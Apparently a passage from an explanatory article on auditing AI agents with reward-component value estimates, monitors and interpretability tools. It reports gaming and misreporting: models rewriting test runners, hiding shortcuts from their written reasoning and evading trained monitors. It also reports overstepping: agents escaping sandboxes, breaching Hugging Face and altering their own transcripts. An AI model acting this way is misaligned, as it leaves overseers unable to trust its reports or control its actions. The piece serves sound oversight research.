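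One major investigation in 2026 had to rely on evidence other than value estimates. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on the published reports, describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' own written reasoning. They couldn't query the main model involved. The agents had also looked for ways to fake or delete their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

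A developer who wants to use component values after an incident should keep a working copy of the exact model and store the records where the agent can't change them.

### What to put in the record

For the car that waited behind the tractor, an audit record could look like this:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| State | Sensor data, the policy's memory, and the simulator's saved state if there is one |
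| Alternatives | Wait, overtake and side road, with the reason for choosing these for comparison |
| Component values | An estimate and error for each action, such as −1 ± 0.2 for collisions when waiting and −4 ± 1.5 when overtaking |
| Weights | The weight of each component, and any rescaling or bonus outside the reward code |
| Model version | Exact versions of the actor, critic and reward code, and whether the actor's randomness was on |
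| Faithfulness checks | A separate result for each check, including "not run" |

The explanation depends on the difference between the two actions' estimates, so the errors in both matter. The collision estimates differ by 3, and if their errors are independent, the error in that difference is $\sqrt{0.2^2+1.5^2}\approx1.5$. Nearly all of that error comes from the action the car rejected, so a record that gave an error only for the chosen action would make the explanation look far more precise than it is.

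Each check needs its own result because a record can pass one and fail another. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) divides the auditability of a reinforcement learning agent into six properties, including the integrity of the log, agreement with the agent's behaviour and the reliability of its value model. A log can be complete and unaltered but contain useless value estimates, and a single "audited" label would hide this.

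A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, too many for a full record of each. It can save the state and model version every time, and the component values can be computed only when someone needs them, because the same heads will give the same estimates for the same state. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging every training attempt in full, with its reward components and flags for suspicious behaviour, so that engineers can investigate new questions about old runs without repeating them.

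### What the components leave out

Even a complete record covers only the objectives included in the reward. Suppose a car passes very close to cyclists, and its reward has no component for its distance from them. The chart might show a gain of 2 for progress and no loss on any other component. This would be correct, but a reader could easily conclude that there was no reason to avoid passing so closely.

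An agent can also acquire a goal that was never a component, as did the agent that collected keys it couldn't use. The chart has no bar for such a goal, so it will show the agent's actions as driven by whichever rewards they happened to bring. Zero-weight heads can forecast outcomes that matter but earn no reward, such as close passes, if someone thinks of those outcomes in advance. Nadaf's software library includes a distortion index, which scores how well a set of tests covers each quality on a list. The index draws on a theory that predicts gaming wherever coverage is poor. But people have to write the list, and the index can't detect a quality they left off.

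A component can also be present but measure the wrong thing. Wong and colleagues gave a model 3 points in one of their environments for code that passed its tests, and the model learned to replace the function that ran them. A value head for "tests passed" could correctly forecast 3 points for this trick. Its forecasts would match the returns and pass a forced-action test, because both checks use the same corrupted measure. As with the coding agent that edited a test, the auditor needs a measure that the agent can't access, such as hidden tests.

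### When training penalises the evidence

A developer can use a monitor in training by penalising the agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Wong and colleagues tried this in the same coding environment, and most of the runs still ended with the model cheating. One monitor was a larger language model that read the code, and the other was a probe that read the trained model's internal activity. They set both to raise false alarms on 5% of acceptable responses.

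The model had learned to evade the monitors. When the larger model was the monitor, 29% of the cheating responses included explanations after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor, and printed test results rose from 5% to 21%. Both made cheating slightly harder to detect. When the probe was the monitor, the model first found forms of cheating that the probe already misclassified. Later, the model's internal activity also shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score.

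For comparison, the team simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. These worked as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate before training, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. So a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once the model trains against it.

In October 2026, Google described a related problem in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more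 frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

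Ordinary training partly protects value heads from this, because the agent tries the actions it overrates and then corrects its estimates. The protection is much weaker if the developer freezes the heads or penalises their forecasts. Suppose a car loses points whenever its collision head forecasts less than −3. The car can avoid the penalty by driving more safely, or by choosing situations where the head underestimates the danger. If the actor and critic share part of a network, training could also change the features the head takes as input.

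A monitor can remain accurate after a model is trained against it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two detectors that read the model's internal activity supplied part of the reward. Cheating stayed low in all three runs with each detector, and after training the detectors still flagged nearly all of the 278 cheating responses in a test set, with few false alarms. Because the test used the same responses before and after training, it shows only that the models had not learned to disguise familiar cheating internally. A new kind of cheating might still have escaped detection.

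The safest arrangement is to train a separate set of heads for the auditor on logged runs, and never use them in the reward or to choose which version of the agent to release. Choosing the version with the best-looking chart is a weaker form of training the agent to produce good-looking charts.

### Combining the charts with other evidence

The evidence available depends on the agent. A robot that writes no reasoning may have good value heads, while a language model usually writes out its reasoning but has no heads for separate objectives. Researchers can also use tools that translate a language model's internal activity into text.

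| Evidence | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Component values | Which named objectives favoured an action, and by how much | Covers only those objectives, and may describe a network that didn't choose the action |
| Written reasoning | Plans and goals that nobody listed in advance | The model can leave out or disguise its reasons |
| Translated internal activity | Reasons that the model didn't write down | The translation may be wrong |

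Written reasoning can be very useful when someone reads it in time. According to Henry, OpenAI said that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the system wasn't running. Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

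Partly because of these changes, Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards monitoring internal activity and investigating incidents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the tools. One model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be faithful. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's belief that it was being tested didn't appear in its output. The team checked these findings with other methods, and Lindsey doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

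An auditor can use one source of evidence to decide what to test with another. For the coding agent, component values could show that editing the test brought more reward, even if the agent described the edit as routine maintenance in its reasoning. Translated activity might then suggest that the agent expected the user not to check. To test this, the auditor could tell the agent in some runs that the user will read every change, and see whether it edits the test less often in those runs.

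A second source can also reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers apply another check to the 575 flagged decisions, and it confirms 90% of the bad ones and clears 90% of the acceptable ones. About 122 alarms would remain, and 72 of them (59%) would be real, but the second check would wrongly clear 8 bad decisions. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second chart from the same value heads would probably repeat the first one's errors, so the second check should come from a different source, such as the agent's reasoning or a simulator.
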